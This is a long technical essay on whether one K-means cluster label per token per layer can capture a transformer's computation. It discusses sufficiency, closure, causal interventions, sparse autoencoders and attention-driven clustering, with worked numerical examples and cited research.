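# Whether One Cluster Label per Token per Layer Captures a Transformer's Computation

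## What a cluster label is and what it would have to do

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current large language models. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Each token starts as a vector, a long list of numbers, which a stack of layers then revises. The vector for one token at one layer is an activation (called a "hidden state" in some papers).

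The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation, so a text of a thousand tokens yields 32,000 activations, or about 131 million numbers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a feed-forward part, which transforms the vector at a single position. Each part adds its output to the vector instead of overwriting it, so a token's activation at layer 20 is the sum of its starting vector and everything the first 20 layers have added. This running sum is the residual stream, a view of the transformer that goes back to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes it as a communication channel that all the model's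 components share. All the information layer 21 uses about a token comes from that token's activation at layer 20 or, through attention, from the activations of earlier tokens.

Nobody can read 131 million numbers. Sorting each layer's activations into groups and keeping only each activation's group number can make them manageable.

### K-means and what it leaves out

K-means is the standard way to do the sorting. A researcher runs a large amount of text through the model, collects the activations at one layer and chooses a number of groups, K. The algorithm places K centres, for instance on K activations picked at random. It then assigns every activation to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its assigned activations, and repeats these two steps until no activation changes group. The total squared distance from activations to their centres never rises, so the procedure always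 stops. But it can stop at a poor solution, depending on where the centres began, so *PathFinder* (İrsoy and Alpaydın, 2022) ran it from ten random starts and kept the result with the smallest error.

Suppose six activations are the single numbers 1, 2, 3, 10, 11 and 15, K is 2, and the centres start at 1 and 2. In the first round, only the 1 stays with the first centre, and the second centre moves to the mean of the other five, 8.2. The 2 and 3 are now closer to the first centre, so they join its cluster, and the means become 2 and 12. Nothing changes after that, so the algorithm stops. The number 15 is now represented only as a member of the upper cluster.

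The final mean is the cluster's centroid, and the offset is the difference between an activation and that centroid. For example, an activation of 15 in a cluster with centroid 12 has an offset of 3. In general, h = μ + r, where h is the activation, μ is the centroid of its cluster and r is the offset. The cluster label determines μ but not r.

The centres also divide up the whole space, including regions where no activation has ever landed, because every possible vector is nearest to some centre (ties aside). The border between two neighbouring cells is flat and consists of the points equally far from both centres. Where the borders run depends on how one measures distance. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) reviews findings that activations grow roughly exponentially in length from layer to layer, and that a few "outlier" dimensions hold values far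 larger than the rest. Those dimensions have the most influence on Euclidean distance. Researchers often subtract the overall mean and rescale all activations to the same length before they cluster, which discards both the offset and the length.

The number of clusters, K, also matters. İrsoy and Alpaydın point out that too few clusters force unlike activations together, while too many split natural groups for no benefit, and they advise erring towards many. That advice is sensible for a person who wants to look at the clusters, but it has a limit if the labels are meant to explain computation. If every activation had its own cluster, the labels would lose no information but would not explain anything.

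### The rival description

Most current work on the inside of language models instead describes an activation as a sum of several features, each a direction in the space with its own strength. One feature might stand for "this is a French word" and another for "inside a quotation". A model can hold more features than it has dimensions if the directions overlap a little and few of them are active at once. This is called superposition. To recover the features, researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that converts an activation into a long list of feature strengths and back. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) describes this training as a balance between reproducing the original activation and keeping most of the strengths at zero. In practice the reproduction is never perfect, so SAEs lose information too.

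In these terms, a centroid is a sum with one term, whose weight is always 1. If an activation is the sum of a "French word" feature and an "inside a quotation" feature, a label can record both only if that combination has its own cluster.

### Networks as machines with discrete states

Researchers were clustering network states before the transformer existed. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman trained a small recurrent network to predict the next word in 10,000 artificial sentences of two or three words. The network took in one word at a time, along with its own previous state. The vocabulary had 29 words, and their input codes contained no information about grammar or meaning. For each word, Elman averaged each of the network's 150 hidden values over all the word's occurrences, then clustered the 29 resulting vectors into a tree. The tree separated nouns from verbs, then divided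 the nouns into animate and inanimate and the verbs by whether they take an object.

A colleague, Tony Plate, warned that averaging alone could produce such a tree, since words of one category appear in similar contexts and their averages would look alike even in an untrained network. But Elman also clustered the about 27,000 individual states, and every one was on the branch for its own word. No two states within a branch were identical, and occurrences of "boy" at the start of a sentence were grouped apart from those at the end. A state's offset within its word's cluster therefore reflected the context. Elman counted this variation as an advantage because it let the network keep track of particular occurrences as well as general types.

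Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1988), in *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*, had already tried a network of the same design on strings from a finite-state grammar. Such a grammar has a fixed set of nodes, and the current node alone determines which symbols may come next, so it is close to the easiest case for cluster labels. The network could learn to recognise the grammar perfectly, and its clusters encoded information about the whole path so far, to the extent that this helped with prediction.

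*PathFinder* applies the idea to layers instead of time steps. İrsoy and Alpaydın cluster each hidden layer of a trained network separately, count how many inputs pass from each cluster to each cluster in the next layer, and propose to read the network as "a machine that moves from one discrete state" to another. Their main example is a network that classifies handwritten digits. With 30 clusters in one layer and 15 in the next, 97.3 per cent of the zeros start in one of four clusters, which correspond to four ways of writing a zero, and then move to cluster 7.

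The same experiment contains a small counterexample to a strict reading of the machine. Nearly all the images in cluster 3 of the last hidden layer are ones the network classifies as a 6, but a few are ones it classifies as a 0. The output is computed from that hidden layer alone, so for those few images the offset must have determined the output, not the label. Such cases are rare, and İrsoy and Alpaydın present them as outliers worth inspecting. They only counted transitions, without altering anything inside the network, and none of their networks was a transformer. The machine would also be more complicated in a transformer, because attention makes a token's next state depend on the states of all the tokens before it. A row of labels would update together, instead of one label following a single path as in the digit network.

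### Three claims that are easy to run together

"The label captures the activation" can mean at least three things. The descriptive claim is that activations with the same label come from tokens that are alike in some way, such as all being nouns, place names or full stops. Elman's tree is evidence for this kind of claim. The predictive claim is that the label helps an observer predict what the model will do, as cluster 7 helps predict the answer "zero". The causal claim is that the label is a unit of the model's computation. If so, replacing an activation with another that has the same label doesn't change the model's next step. A label is faithful on a stated set of inputs if it has this property there.

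A cluster label can easily predict a model's output without helping to cause it. Suppose the medical texts in a corpus are mostly in the past tense. A "medical" cluster will then predict past-tense verbs well, even if the later layers get the tense entirely from the offset and use nothing the cluster stands for. Probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a property off the activations, have the same weakness. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, constructed a network in which a probe finds information that, by design, plays no part in the output.

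The causal claim is the strongest of the three, but it does not imply the descriptive one. A faithful label could group tokens that a person would see as unrelated, as long as the later layers process them the same way.

### Two tests of the causal claim

Both tests stop the model partway, change an activation and let the remaining layers run. In centroid replacement, the experimenter replaces the activation with its cluster's centroid. In a same-label swap, the experimenter replaces it with a real activation from elsewhere in the data that has the same label. The experimenter then compares the model's predictions before and after the change, often using KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are equal. If the label is faithful, a same-label swap should leave the predictions unchanged.

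The two tests differ in severity. In the upper cluster of 10, 11 and 15, the centroid is 12. If the next layer only checks whether the number exceeds 5, the label passes both tests. If it checks whether the number exceeds 14, centroid replacement changes the result for one of the three numbers, the 15, while swapping each number for a random other member changes the result two times out of three. This is partly because, in a large cluster, a randomly chosen member is on average twice as far from a given activation, in squared distance, as the centroid is. A label can therefore look nearly faithful under centroid replacement because the replacement changed the activations only slightly.

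Centroid replacement can also be too harsh. No input ever produced the number 12, and the later layers may work poorly on a vector unlike any they received in training. (For example, the mean of several vectors of equal length that point in different directions is shorter than all of them.) *Causal Scrubbing*, a 2022 paper by Lawrence Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues for this reason against the common practice of replacing part of a network's activity with its average over a dataset. Averaging removes variation the model normally receives and takes the model outside its normal range, with unpredictable effects on performance. Chan and colleagues recommend substituting real activations from other inputs, as the same-label swap does.

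The swap is a special case of what Geiger and colleagues call an interchange intervention. In their example, a network adds three numbers, and the hypothesis is that it stores the sum of the first two at some location. We run the network on 1, 2 and 3, but replace the activation at that location with the one from a run on 4, 5 and 6. If the hypothesis is right, the network should output 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. When such predictions hold for every pair of inputs and every variable in the hypothesis, the simple algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning a shorter description in which interventions have the same effects as in the network. For a same-label swap, the prediction is that the output stays the same. For example, inserting the activation from a run on 0, 3 and 9 into the run on 1, 2 and 3 should still give 6, because 0 + 3 = 1 + 2.

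A prediction of no change also comes true at a location the network never uses. A convincing experiment must therefore also include swaps between different labels, and those swaps must have an effect.

Causal scrubbing applies swaps throughout a network. The researcher states which activations a hypothesis treats as equivalent, and the procedure replaces each with a random equivalent, then does the same for that activation's inputs, back to the network's input. Testing the claim that one label per token per layer is enough would require something comparable, with swaps at every token and every layer together. A single swap at a single layer tests much less. A cluster label that failed a swap test would not be unusual, since Redwood's own hypotheses also fell short. For a small transformer that checks whether parentheses balance, three claims about its attention heads, tested jointly, recovered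 72 per cent of the performance. A first account of how a two-layer language model continues patterns from earlier in a text recovered 35 per cent, and a heavily revised one recovered 86 per cent. Buck Shlegeris, a co-author of the work, later commented that the method makes explanations look bad "because they actually are unimpressive", and that he doubted anyone had produced a very faithful one for a model beyond toy size.

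If two properties always occur together in the data, passing the test doesn't show which of them the model uses, because no swap within that data can separate them. Causal scrubbing also never swaps activations that are only approximately equal on a continuous quantity, which Chan and colleagues regard as a shortcoming. A cluster label has the opposite problem, because it permits a swap between any two members of a cell, even if they lie at opposite edges.

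Steering is a different experiment that is easily confused with these. It overwrites an activation with the centroid of another cluster, which can change the model's text to match. Geiger and colleagues (2025) make clear that controlling a network this way does not reveal how it reasons. A change in the text shows that the later layers respond to the centroid, but not whether they also use the offset.

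Replacing an activation with a cluster label is what the same paper calls a value merge, in which many values of a variable become one. Merging is often right. If a bird pecks at anything red, it is misleading to say that crimson made it peck, since scarlet would have done so too. The paper also takes a network that computes the larger of two numbers and merges a pair of its internal values into one bit, which records whether the first number is at least as large as the second. That bit is enough only because the output step in the simplified model can still look up the two numbers. But a label for a whole activation would have to carry every detail the later layers use, because the activation is all they receive at that token's position.

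## What one label can carry in principle

If we hold everything in one run of a model fixed except h, the activation of one token at, say, layer 20, the remaining layers act as a function F that turns h into next-token probabilities. A label is sufficient, meaning it carries every detail the later layers use, if F(h) = F(h′) for any two activations h and h′ in the same cluster. F also depends on the other tokens in the text, so the equality has to hold for every text in the stated set of inputs.

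Sufficiency concerns only the computation's final output. Describing the model as a machine that moves from label to label also requires closure, meaning that the labels at one layer determine the labels at the next.

### Sufficiency

*Visual Causal Feature Learning* (Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt, 2014) defines the same condition for images and behaviour. Two images belong to one causal class if the behaviour is equally likely whichever one is deliberately shown. They belong to one observational class if the behaviour is equally likely whichever one occurs without intervention. In the paper's example, one hidden coin toss puts a vertical bar in the image and separately makes the behaviour more likely. A second coin toss puts in a horizontal bar, which itself makes the behaviour more likely. Both bars predict the behaviour well, but only painting in a horizontal one changes it.

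In a transformer, the earlier tokens act like the first coin. They shape this token's activation, and they also affect the output separately, because later layers attend to them directly. Clusters can therefore correlate strongly with the model's predictions even if F does not depend on the differences between clusters.

Chalupka and colleagues prove that, except in cases of measure zero, images in the same observational class also share a causal class, so an experimenter needs to test only one image from each observational class. K-means has no such guarantee because it groups activations without considering their effects.

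Exact sufficiency is in fact impossible over the whole space, for a simple reason. K-means cells fill the space and touch along their borders. The layers of a standard transformer compute continuous functions, so a tiny change in h makes only a tiny change in F(h). If F were constant on every cell, two cells with a common border would have to give the same output, because an arbitrarily small step leads from one to the other. The same holds for their neighbours, and so on through the whole space. F would then be constant everywhere, and the activation would make no difference at all. (Models that route tokens to different sub-networks can jump at the routing borders, but those have no reason to coincide with the cluster borders.)

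The condition can still hold exactly for the activations that real text produces, provided they leave gaps along the borders. Otherwise the label can be at most approximately sufficient. Geiger and colleagues, in *Causal Abstraction*, define a graded version in which the researcher chooses a distance between results, a distribution of interventions to sample from, and a statistic such as the mean. The choice of statistic matters because a mean can be tiny even if the label fails badly for one activation in a thousand. An earlier definition by Beckers and colleagues used the maximum instead.

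Small errors can also add up. Suppose swapping one token's activation never moves any next-token probability by more than 0.001, whatever the other activations are. Swapping the activations of a thousand tokens takes a thousand such steps, so in the worst case it could move a probability from 0 to 1. A good result for single swaps therefore doesn't guarantee a good result for a whole row of labels, unless single swaps have no effect at all.

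### The same clusters in two models

A single-number activation, h, shows how much depends on the later layers. Suppose h is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1. K-means with two clusters splits this range at 0 and puts the centroids at −0.5 and 0.5. The variance of h is 1/3 overall and 1/12 within each cluster, where h is spread evenly over a range of length 1. The labels therefore explain 75 per cent of the variance.

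A model could turn h into the probability of some token through the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. In a gentle model, where x = 4h, an activation of 0.1 gives a probability of 0.60, but its centroid gives 0.88. In a steep model, where x = 100h, both give almost exactly 1. Replacing activations with their centroids changes the gentle model's probability by 0.11 on average, and the steep model's by only 0.007, because the steep model's output depends almost entirely on the sign of h, which the label records. The steep model's error is large only for activations very close to zero. For example, an h of 0.01 gives 0.73, while its centroid gives almost exactly 1.

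Adding a third cluster improves the reconstruction but can make the label worse. K-means then splits the range into equal thirds, with centroids at −2/3, 0 and 2/3, and the variance explained rises to 89 per cent. The gentle model's average error falls to 0.08, but the steep model's rises to 0.16, more than twenty times its value with two clusters, because the middle cluster straddles zero. Its centroid gives a probability of 0.5, whereas nearly all the real activations in that cluster give something close to 0 or 1.

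The problem remains even when the groups are well separated. Suppose an activation has two numbers, the first always 10 or −10 and the second always 1 or −1, with all four combinations equally common. K-means with two clusters splits on the first number and explains 99 per cent of the variance (100 parts out of 101). If the next layer uses only the second number, the label contains none of the information that layer uses. K-means minimises the size of the offsets, but an offset's effect on the output also depends on its direction and on how strongly the later layers respond to that direction. We therefore can't determine whether a label is faithful from any reconstruction score below 100 per cent.

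### Closure

When two numbers are rounded down to multiples of ten, the results don't determine the original numbers' sum, even if that sum is rounded the same way. For example, 12 and 13 both round to 10, and their sum, 25, rounds to 20. But 17 and 15 also both round to 10, and their sum, 32, rounds to 30 because the last digits carry. Geiger and colleagues use this case to illustrate their graded measure. Predicting the rounded sum by adding the rounded numbers gives an average error of 4.5, because 45 of the 100 possible pairs of last digits carry and each carry makes the prediction 10 too low.

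If the label is instead a number's last digit, two numbers labeled 7 and 5 always have a sum labeled 2, whatever their other digits are. Both labels discard information, but only the last-digit label of a sum can be worked out from the labels of the numbers being added.

The general theory concerns Markov chains, processes in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and stay fixed over time. *Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics* (2016) uses a textbook example, the weather in the Land of Oz, where each day brings rain, snow or sun. Rain and snow can share the label "bad" because the chance of sun tomorrow is the same after either. If sun were less likely after snow than after rain, a forecaster who knew only that today was bad could predict tomorrow better by learning whether it had rained or snowed.

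*Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics* (2026) sets out the Kemeny–Snell lumpability theorem. It states that the labels form a Markov chain for every starting distribution if and only if all states with the same label have the same probabilities of moving to each label. When this condition fails, earlier labels help predict the next one for at least some starting distributions, because they carry information about the state that the current label leaves out.

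For any given nontrivial grouping of states, a Markov chain picked at random satisfies exact closure with probability zero, as *Information-Theoretic Reduction of Markov Chains* (2022) points out. This doesn't prove that labels fail, because a trained network isn't picked at random and researchers fit the clusters to its activations afterwards. But it does mean that researchers need to test for closure before relying on it.

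In a transformer, layers take the place of time steps, and the state is the activations at one layer for all tokens up to and including a given token. Because attention brings in information from earlier tokens, closure requires that the labels of all these tokens together determine the given token's label at the next layer, even if its own label alone does not.

Suppose the token "bank" falls in cluster 7 at layer 5. At layer 6 it moves to cluster 12 if "river" came earlier in the text and to cluster 30 if "loan" did. A table of single-token transitions, like the one İrsoy and Alpaydın built for their digit network, leaves out attention, so it would show cluster 7 splitting between clusters 12 and 30 as if by chance. Closure may still hold, because the labels of the earlier tokens may determine which cluster "bank" moves to.

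Even when a token's cluster at one layer usually predicts its cluster at the next, the labels can still miss what attention contributes. Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so many tokens may move to the corresponding cluster at the next layer regardless of what attention brings in. The few exceptions may be the cases where attention matters.

A complete table would be too large to build, because 100 clusters and 1,000 tokens give 100^1000, or 10^2000, possible rows of labels. Computing with the labels therefore requires a compact rule for getting from one row to the next. The obvious rule is to run the layer on the centroids and assign each result to its nearest centroid. This is centroid replacement applied to every token at once.

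In *Software in the natural world*, Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024) use closure to define software. When a script runs the command c = a + b, the value of c depends on a and b, not on electron spins in the transistors. They call a coarse description informationally closed if a full record of the fine detail predicts the description's future no better than the description's own past does. They prove that this is equivalent to causal closure, in which every difference that matters for the coarse level is visible at that level. The equivalence guarantees the results of interventions only if the researcher can observe the whole system. This is seldom possible with a brain but is possible with a transformer, whose activations can all be recorded.

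Rosas and colleagues also distinguish strong lumpability, which depends only on the transition probabilities, from weak lumpability, which holds only for particular starting conditions. By analogy, a set of labels could be closed when the model processes encyclopedia articles but not when it processes computer code.

Neither closure nor sufficiency implies the other. If every activation has the same label, the labels are perfectly closed but carry no information, a case Rosas and colleagues treat as a trivial computation. Conversely, the current labels could determine the output but not the next labels if the next layer's clusters separate activations by a difference that no later layer uses.

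Both conditions mean something only because K-means restricts how activations get their labels. If a researcher instead grouped activations by their effect on the output, the labels would be sufficient by definition. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove a related result about causal abstraction in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. If a researcher may apply any reversible function to the activations before looking for an algorithm's variables in them, then under fairly weak assumptions every network matches every algorithm. They found such functions for untrained language models with random weights, on the task of identifying which of two people in a sentence receives something. Swaps through these functions had the predicted effect 100 per cent of the time.

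K-means is far more restricted because it places its centres without using the output. If labels made this way pass a swap test, that is evidence about the model.

### Counting bits

A label from K clusters can carry at most log₂ K bits, because that many yes-or-no answers are enough to pick out one of K options. *Codebook Features* (Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman, 2023) calculates such limits for networks trained to pass on only vectors from a fixed list, called codes. If a network can choose several codes at once, the limit is log₂ of the number of possible selections.

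| What passes through | Bits at most |
|---|---|
| 1 code from a list of 10,000 | 14 |
| 8 codes from a list of 10,000 | 91 |
| 100 codes from a list of 10,000 | 804 |
| 1,024 numbers of 4 bits each | 4,096 |
| 1,024 numbers of 16 bits each | 16,384 |

One label per token per layer corresponds to the top row, and an ordinary activation of 1,024 numbers to the bottom row. The networks in *Codebook Features* could carry much more information than the top row suggests, because each list restricts the output of one attention head or one feed-forward part but not the residual stream that collects these outputs. Their largest model has 16 attention heads in each layer. With eight codes per head, the heads can pass on 16 × 91 = 1,456 bits per token in every layer, about a hundred times the 14 bits in one label, and the stream also keeps what earlier layers added. Good performance from such a network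 is therefore weak evidence that 14 bits would be enough.

Many language models have vocabularies of about 50,000 tokens, so with 10,000 clusters at the first layer, some different tokens must share a label before any context has come in. At the last layer, the model computes the next-token probabilities from a single token's activation, so 10,000 labels allow at most 10,000 different sets of probabilities. The limit is less restrictive in the middle layers, because information can be spread over several tokens and attention can collect it. The labels for a thousand tokens can together hold up to about 14,000 bits.

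Combinations of features are harder to record. Suppose twelve binary features vary independently, such as whether the text is in French, whether the token is inside a quotation, and whether the verb is in the past tense. A clustering that records all twelve needs a cluster for each of the 2^12 = 4,096 combinations. Twenty features would need about a million clusters, and thirty about a billion. A sum of features needs only twelve directions for the original twelve, and under superposition these may fit into fewer than twelve dimensions. With 64 clusters, a label could record six of the twelve features in full, and the other six would end up in the offset.

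Rules are also clumsier to state in terms of clusters. If a later layer responds to the feature "inside a quotation", a description that uses directions states this once, while one that uses clusters has to repeat it for each of the 2,048 clusters with that feature. The clusters' numbers don't show what they have in common.

### Why the counts may overstate the loss

All these figures are upper limits. An activation that could carry 16,384 bits may carry far fewer that affect the output, and the last binary digits of each number may be mostly rounding noise.

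Real features are also far from independent. The names of the twelve months, for example, exclude one another, so representing them takes twelve clusters, or thirteen with one for "no month", and about as many directions. Clusters lose less when features exclude one another than when they combine freely, so how much is lost depends on which kind of feature a model mostly uses.

Tamkin and colleagues trained a network on sequences from an artificial machine with 100 states. They gave it 10,000 codes at each feed-forward layer, of which between 11 and 1,027 were active by the end. Contexts that shared a code tended to have similar next-token distributions, so the network had mostly merged contexts whose differences hardly mattered for prediction. This shows that a network can use few of the distinctions available to it. It doesn't show how many an ordinary language model uses, because training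 forced this network to use codes and its data were far simpler than language.

The reply is weaker for features that come in degrees, such as how positive a review sounds. Tamkin and colleagues also worry that separate points can't express these well, and suggest that a network could activate several codes at once, spread them over neighbouring tokens, or keep a separate code for each level. One label per token rules out the first option, and the last requires a cluster for every combination of levels, so three independent features with ten levels each need 1,000 clusters.

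They also note that a direction can hide discrete structure. For example, a network could compute x, 2x − 1 and 5x − 7 from a feature's strength x and respond only to which of the three is largest. The first is largest when x is below 1, the second when x is between 1 and 2, and the third when x is above 2. As with the steep logistic function, the later layers would then use only the level of x (low, medium or high), and three well-placed clusters would describe the computation better than the exact strength.

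### Clusters with directions inside them

*SplInterp* (Budd, Ideami and colleagues, 2025) shows that K-means is a special case of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), so the choice between clusters and directions is less stark than the counting suggests. An SAE reconstructs an activation by multiplying each direction by its feature strength and adding up the results. If exactly one feature is on at a time, always with a strength of 1, the decoder can produce only one fixed vector per feature. The vectors that minimise the squared error are then the cluster means, and the training objective becomes exactly the K-means objective.

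Without that restriction, the strengths can vary, so the reconstruction moves with the activation instead of staying at a centroid. The entries can also combine. An SAE that keeps the k strongest of its d features divides the space into as many as "d choose k" regions, one for each set of active features. Budd and colleagues trained SAEs on Google's Gemma-2-2B with 4,096 features, 320 of them active at a time. The number of possible sets has nearly 500 digits, though most of these sets may never occur.

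Inside each region, an SAE's reconstruction is an affine function of the activation, meaning a linear map plus a constant. Budd and colleagues then worked out which piecewise affine function is best if every coordinate used in a region costs a fixed price, λ, on top of the squared error. The answer combines clusters with directions. For an activation in cluster i, the best reconstruction is

x̂ = μᵢ + (the part of the offset that lies along the cluster's main principal components),

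where μᵢ is the centroid. The principal components of a cluster are perpendicular directions, ordered by how much its members vary along them. The optimal function keeps a component if the variance along it exceeds λ and drops it otherwise, so different clusters can keep different numbers of components.

A bare label is therefore optimal for a cluster only if the variance inside it is at most λ in every direction. In the one-number example, the variance inside each cluster is 1/12, or about 0.083. With those two clusters fixed, the label alone is best when λ is 0.1. When λ is 0.05, it is better to record the offset too, which makes the reconstruction perfect.

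The results of a small test matched the theorem. On 100 points in a plane, drawn from three groups, the SAE consistently had lower error than plain K-means but higher error than K-means with one principal component per cluster. The SAE's advantage over plain K-means is unsurprising, since it had 80 directions to choose from and K-means had only three centres. It is more striking that adding one direction per centre was enough to outperform the SAE.

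The gain in accuracy makes the description harder to interpret. Each cluster has its own components, as in mixtures of factor analysers, an established statistical method that describes each cluster by its own centre and directions. The first coordinate in a cluster of French words is therefore unrelated to the first coordinate in a cluster of full stops. An SAE uses the same directions everywhere, so a feature such as "inside a quotation" can keep its meaning from one region to the next. However, interpretable features don't prove that an account is correct. Budd and colleagues cite an experiment by Heap and colleagues in which SAEs trained on transformers with random weights produced features that scored about as well for interpretability as those from a trained model.

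The theorem's only measure of quality is also squared error, so the two-number example applies to it. In that example, the variance inside each cluster is 1, all of it along the second number. If the penalty is 1 or more, the optimal function for those two clusters drops the second number, which is the only one the next layer uses.

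## Whether activations fall into separate groups at all

A cluster label can be exactly sufficient only if activations from real text leave gaps along the borders between clusters. K-means can't show whether such gaps exist, because it returns K clusters from any data with at least K different points. In the one-number example, h was spread evenly from −1 to 1 with no gaps, yet two clusters explained 75 per cent of the variance. For an even spread along a line, K clusters explain 1 − 1/K² of the variance, so twelve would explain 99.3 per cent. A good reconstruction score therefore doesn't show that the model itself sorts its activations into groups.

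### Clustering that can leave points out

Density-based methods identify crowded regions surrounded by sparser space, and they may leave points unassigned. HDBSCAN, a widely used one, first measures the distance from each point to its k-th nearest neighbour, which is short in a crowded region. It then redefines the distance between two points as the largest of their actual distance and their two neighbour distances. This moves isolated points further from everything else. HDBSCAN then joins all the points into a tree with the smallest possible total length and removes the links one by one, longest first. Pieces that hold together over a wide range of cut-off lengths become clusters. Points that drop off before any such cluster has formed count as noise and get no label.

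Among the numbers 1, 2, 3, 10, 11 and 30, the longest link runs from 11 to 30. Cutting it leaves 30 alone, and with a minimum cluster size of two, 30 stays unassigned. The next longest link runs from 3 to 10, and cutting it separates 1, 2 and 3 from 10 and 11. K-means with two clusters must assign 30 to one of them, and its best solution gives 30 its own cluster and merges the other five numbers.

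HDBSCAN determines the number of clusters, but the researcher still chooses k and the minimum cluster size, and both affect the result. If HDBSCAN labels a large share of the points as noise, that doesn't prove the data form a continuum, because it may have missed loose groups. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, the distances between points tend to become similar, which makes crowded regions hard to tell from sparse ones.

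### Why attention might create groups

There is a mathematical reason to expect some grouping. Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues (2023), in *A Mathematical Perspective on Transformers*, treat the tokens of a text as particles on the surface of a sphere and the layers as time. Each particle moves towards a weighted average of all the particles:

velocity of xᵢ = the part of Σⱼ wᵢⱼxⱼ that runs along the sphere's surface,

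where wᵢⱼ = exp(β xᵢ·xⱼ) / Σₖ exp(β xᵢ·xₖ).

The product xᵢ·xⱼ is 1 if tokens i and j point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The weight wᵢⱼ is how much token i attends to token j. A larger β concentrates attention on the most similar tokens.

Suppose token A is 20 degrees from token B and 90 degrees from token C, and β is 5. A then gives 42 per cent of its attention to B, 0.4 per cent to C and the rest to itself. A therefore moves towards B, and C has almost no effect on its path. Once A and B have merged, only the weak pull between the pair and C remains, so they take much longer to merge with C.

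The same happens with many tokens. In simulations, they quickly form a few clusters, which then merge slowly, pair by pair. In three or more dimensions, all the tokens end up at a single point, whatever β is. Geshkovski and colleagues call the long intermediate stage metastable. One label per token would work best during this stage, because the offsets within each cluster would be close to zero.

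The theorem needs strong assumptions, though. Attention normally uses learned query and key matrices to determine how much each token draws from the others, and a learned value matrix to determine what information it draws. The theorem assumes that all three are the identity matrix, which leaves vectors unchanged, at every layer. It also assumes a single attention head and no feed-forward layers.

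The outcome depends heavily on the third matrix, the value matrix, as the same group had shown in *The Emergence of Clusters in Self-Attention Dynamics* (2023). That paper leaves out normalisation and rescales the tokens afterwards. If the value matrix is the identity, the rescaled tokens gather at the corners of a many-sided solid, and if it is minus the identity, they all shrink to zero. If its largest eigenvalue is positive and unrepeated, so that it stretches one direction most, the tokens gather on at most three parallel hyperplanes. Geshkovski and colleagues consider this last case much closer to trained models.

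This is a much weaker kind of clustering, because a hyperplane fixes a token's position in only one direction. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a label for the hyperplane would specify one coordinate, and the offset would have to specify the other 4,095.

Attention alone also doesn't determine how many clusters there should be. *Clustered Attractor Manifolds and Dynamical Condensation in Self-Attention* (2026) analyses another simplified system, with very many tokens and dimensions. Its stable arrangements range from a few large clusters to very many tiny ones. Very broad attention again pulls all the tokens together.

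All these results concern the tokens of one text, and where the clusters form depends on the tokens the text starts with. But a cluster label is supposed to mean the same thing in every text. If each text formed tight groups in its own places, the activations from a million texts could still fill the space without gaps. So even if the theorem held for real transformers, it wouldn't give us a list of states shared across texts.

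### What training does to the collapse

ALBERT, a language model, reuses the same weights at every layer, as one of the assumptions requires. Geshkovski and colleagues ran a paragraph from Wikipedia through it and measured the similarity of every pair of tokens. By the 24th and last layer, many pairs had similarities close to 1, and running the model on to 48 layers strengthened the effect. But similarities near 1 could come from several separate clusters or from a general drift to one point, and ALBERT wasn't trained to run past 24 layers. A smaller version, trained with 12 layers, keeps its tokens spread out through layer 12, but they collapse completely if it runs on to about layer 20.

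Training makes a similar difference in GPT-2 Large, a 36-layer model OpenAI released in 2019. With random weights of the same overall size as the trained ones, most pairs of tokens in a text have a similarity above 0.9 by layer 5, while the similarities stay much more varied with the trained weights. HDBSCAN leaves roughly half the tokens unassigned. The trained model has more clusters than the random one, and its clusters contain fewer tokens and are farther apart.

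The architecture may pull tokens' activations together while training counteracts that pull, because a model must represent tokens differently to predict well. This explanation fits the data, but the data come from an informal experiment on a handful of texts of up to about 500 tokens. Random weights are also not a neutral baseline, because nothing has trained them to keep tokens distinct, so comparing them with trained weights doesn't show that the same pull remains in the trained model.

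The trained model also has about 50 clusters per text, far too many to be a small set of states. If half of a 450-token text falls into 50 clusters, each holds four or five tokens on average. The minimum size was two, so two occurrences of the same word could count as a cluster.

Pham, Nguyen The and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamical Properties of Tokens in Self-Attention and Effects of Positional Encoding*, tested more directly whether collapse does harm. They trained language models on Wikipedia text, constraining the attention weights so that attention alone would shrink all tokens towards zero in one version and drive them outwards in another. Averaged over five runs, perplexity (a measure of prediction error) was 31.63 for the unconstrained model, 32.24 for the shrinking version and 31.12 for the outward one.

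Collapse therefore does some harm, though the differences are only about 2 per cent. The tokens driven outwards still form a few bundles, each with a common direction, so the experiment isn't evidence against clusters as such. Rescaling these tokens to equal length before clustering would make each bundle a tight cluster. Pham and colleagues observed similar bundles in the later layers of complete models, including an unconstrained GPT-2, though in two-dimensional projections, which can hide differences in the other dimensions.

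### Single tokens across many prompts

The clearest groups across different texts come from an experiment with artificial tasks. Wu and Varshney (2024), in *Transformer-based Causal Language Models Perform Clustering*, trained a six-layer transformer on sequences made of an instruction, one input token and one output token. The instruction was a string of symbols that determined the task, which was a small table of inputs and outputs. Many tasks shared the same inputs, so the model had to identify the task from the instruction.

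Wu and Varshney collected the input token's activations from many sequences and clustered them with K-means. Late in training, the clusters matched the tasks with an F1 score above 0.9, where 1 is a perfect match. The model also separated instructions that differed in a single symbol but called for different tasks, so it wasn't just grouping similar-looking strings. Similar clusters appeared in full-sized models given ordinary English instructions from three categories: knowledge, linguistic tasks and translation. At the best layer, the F1 score was 0.959 for LLaMA-7B and 0.887 for GPT-J-6B.

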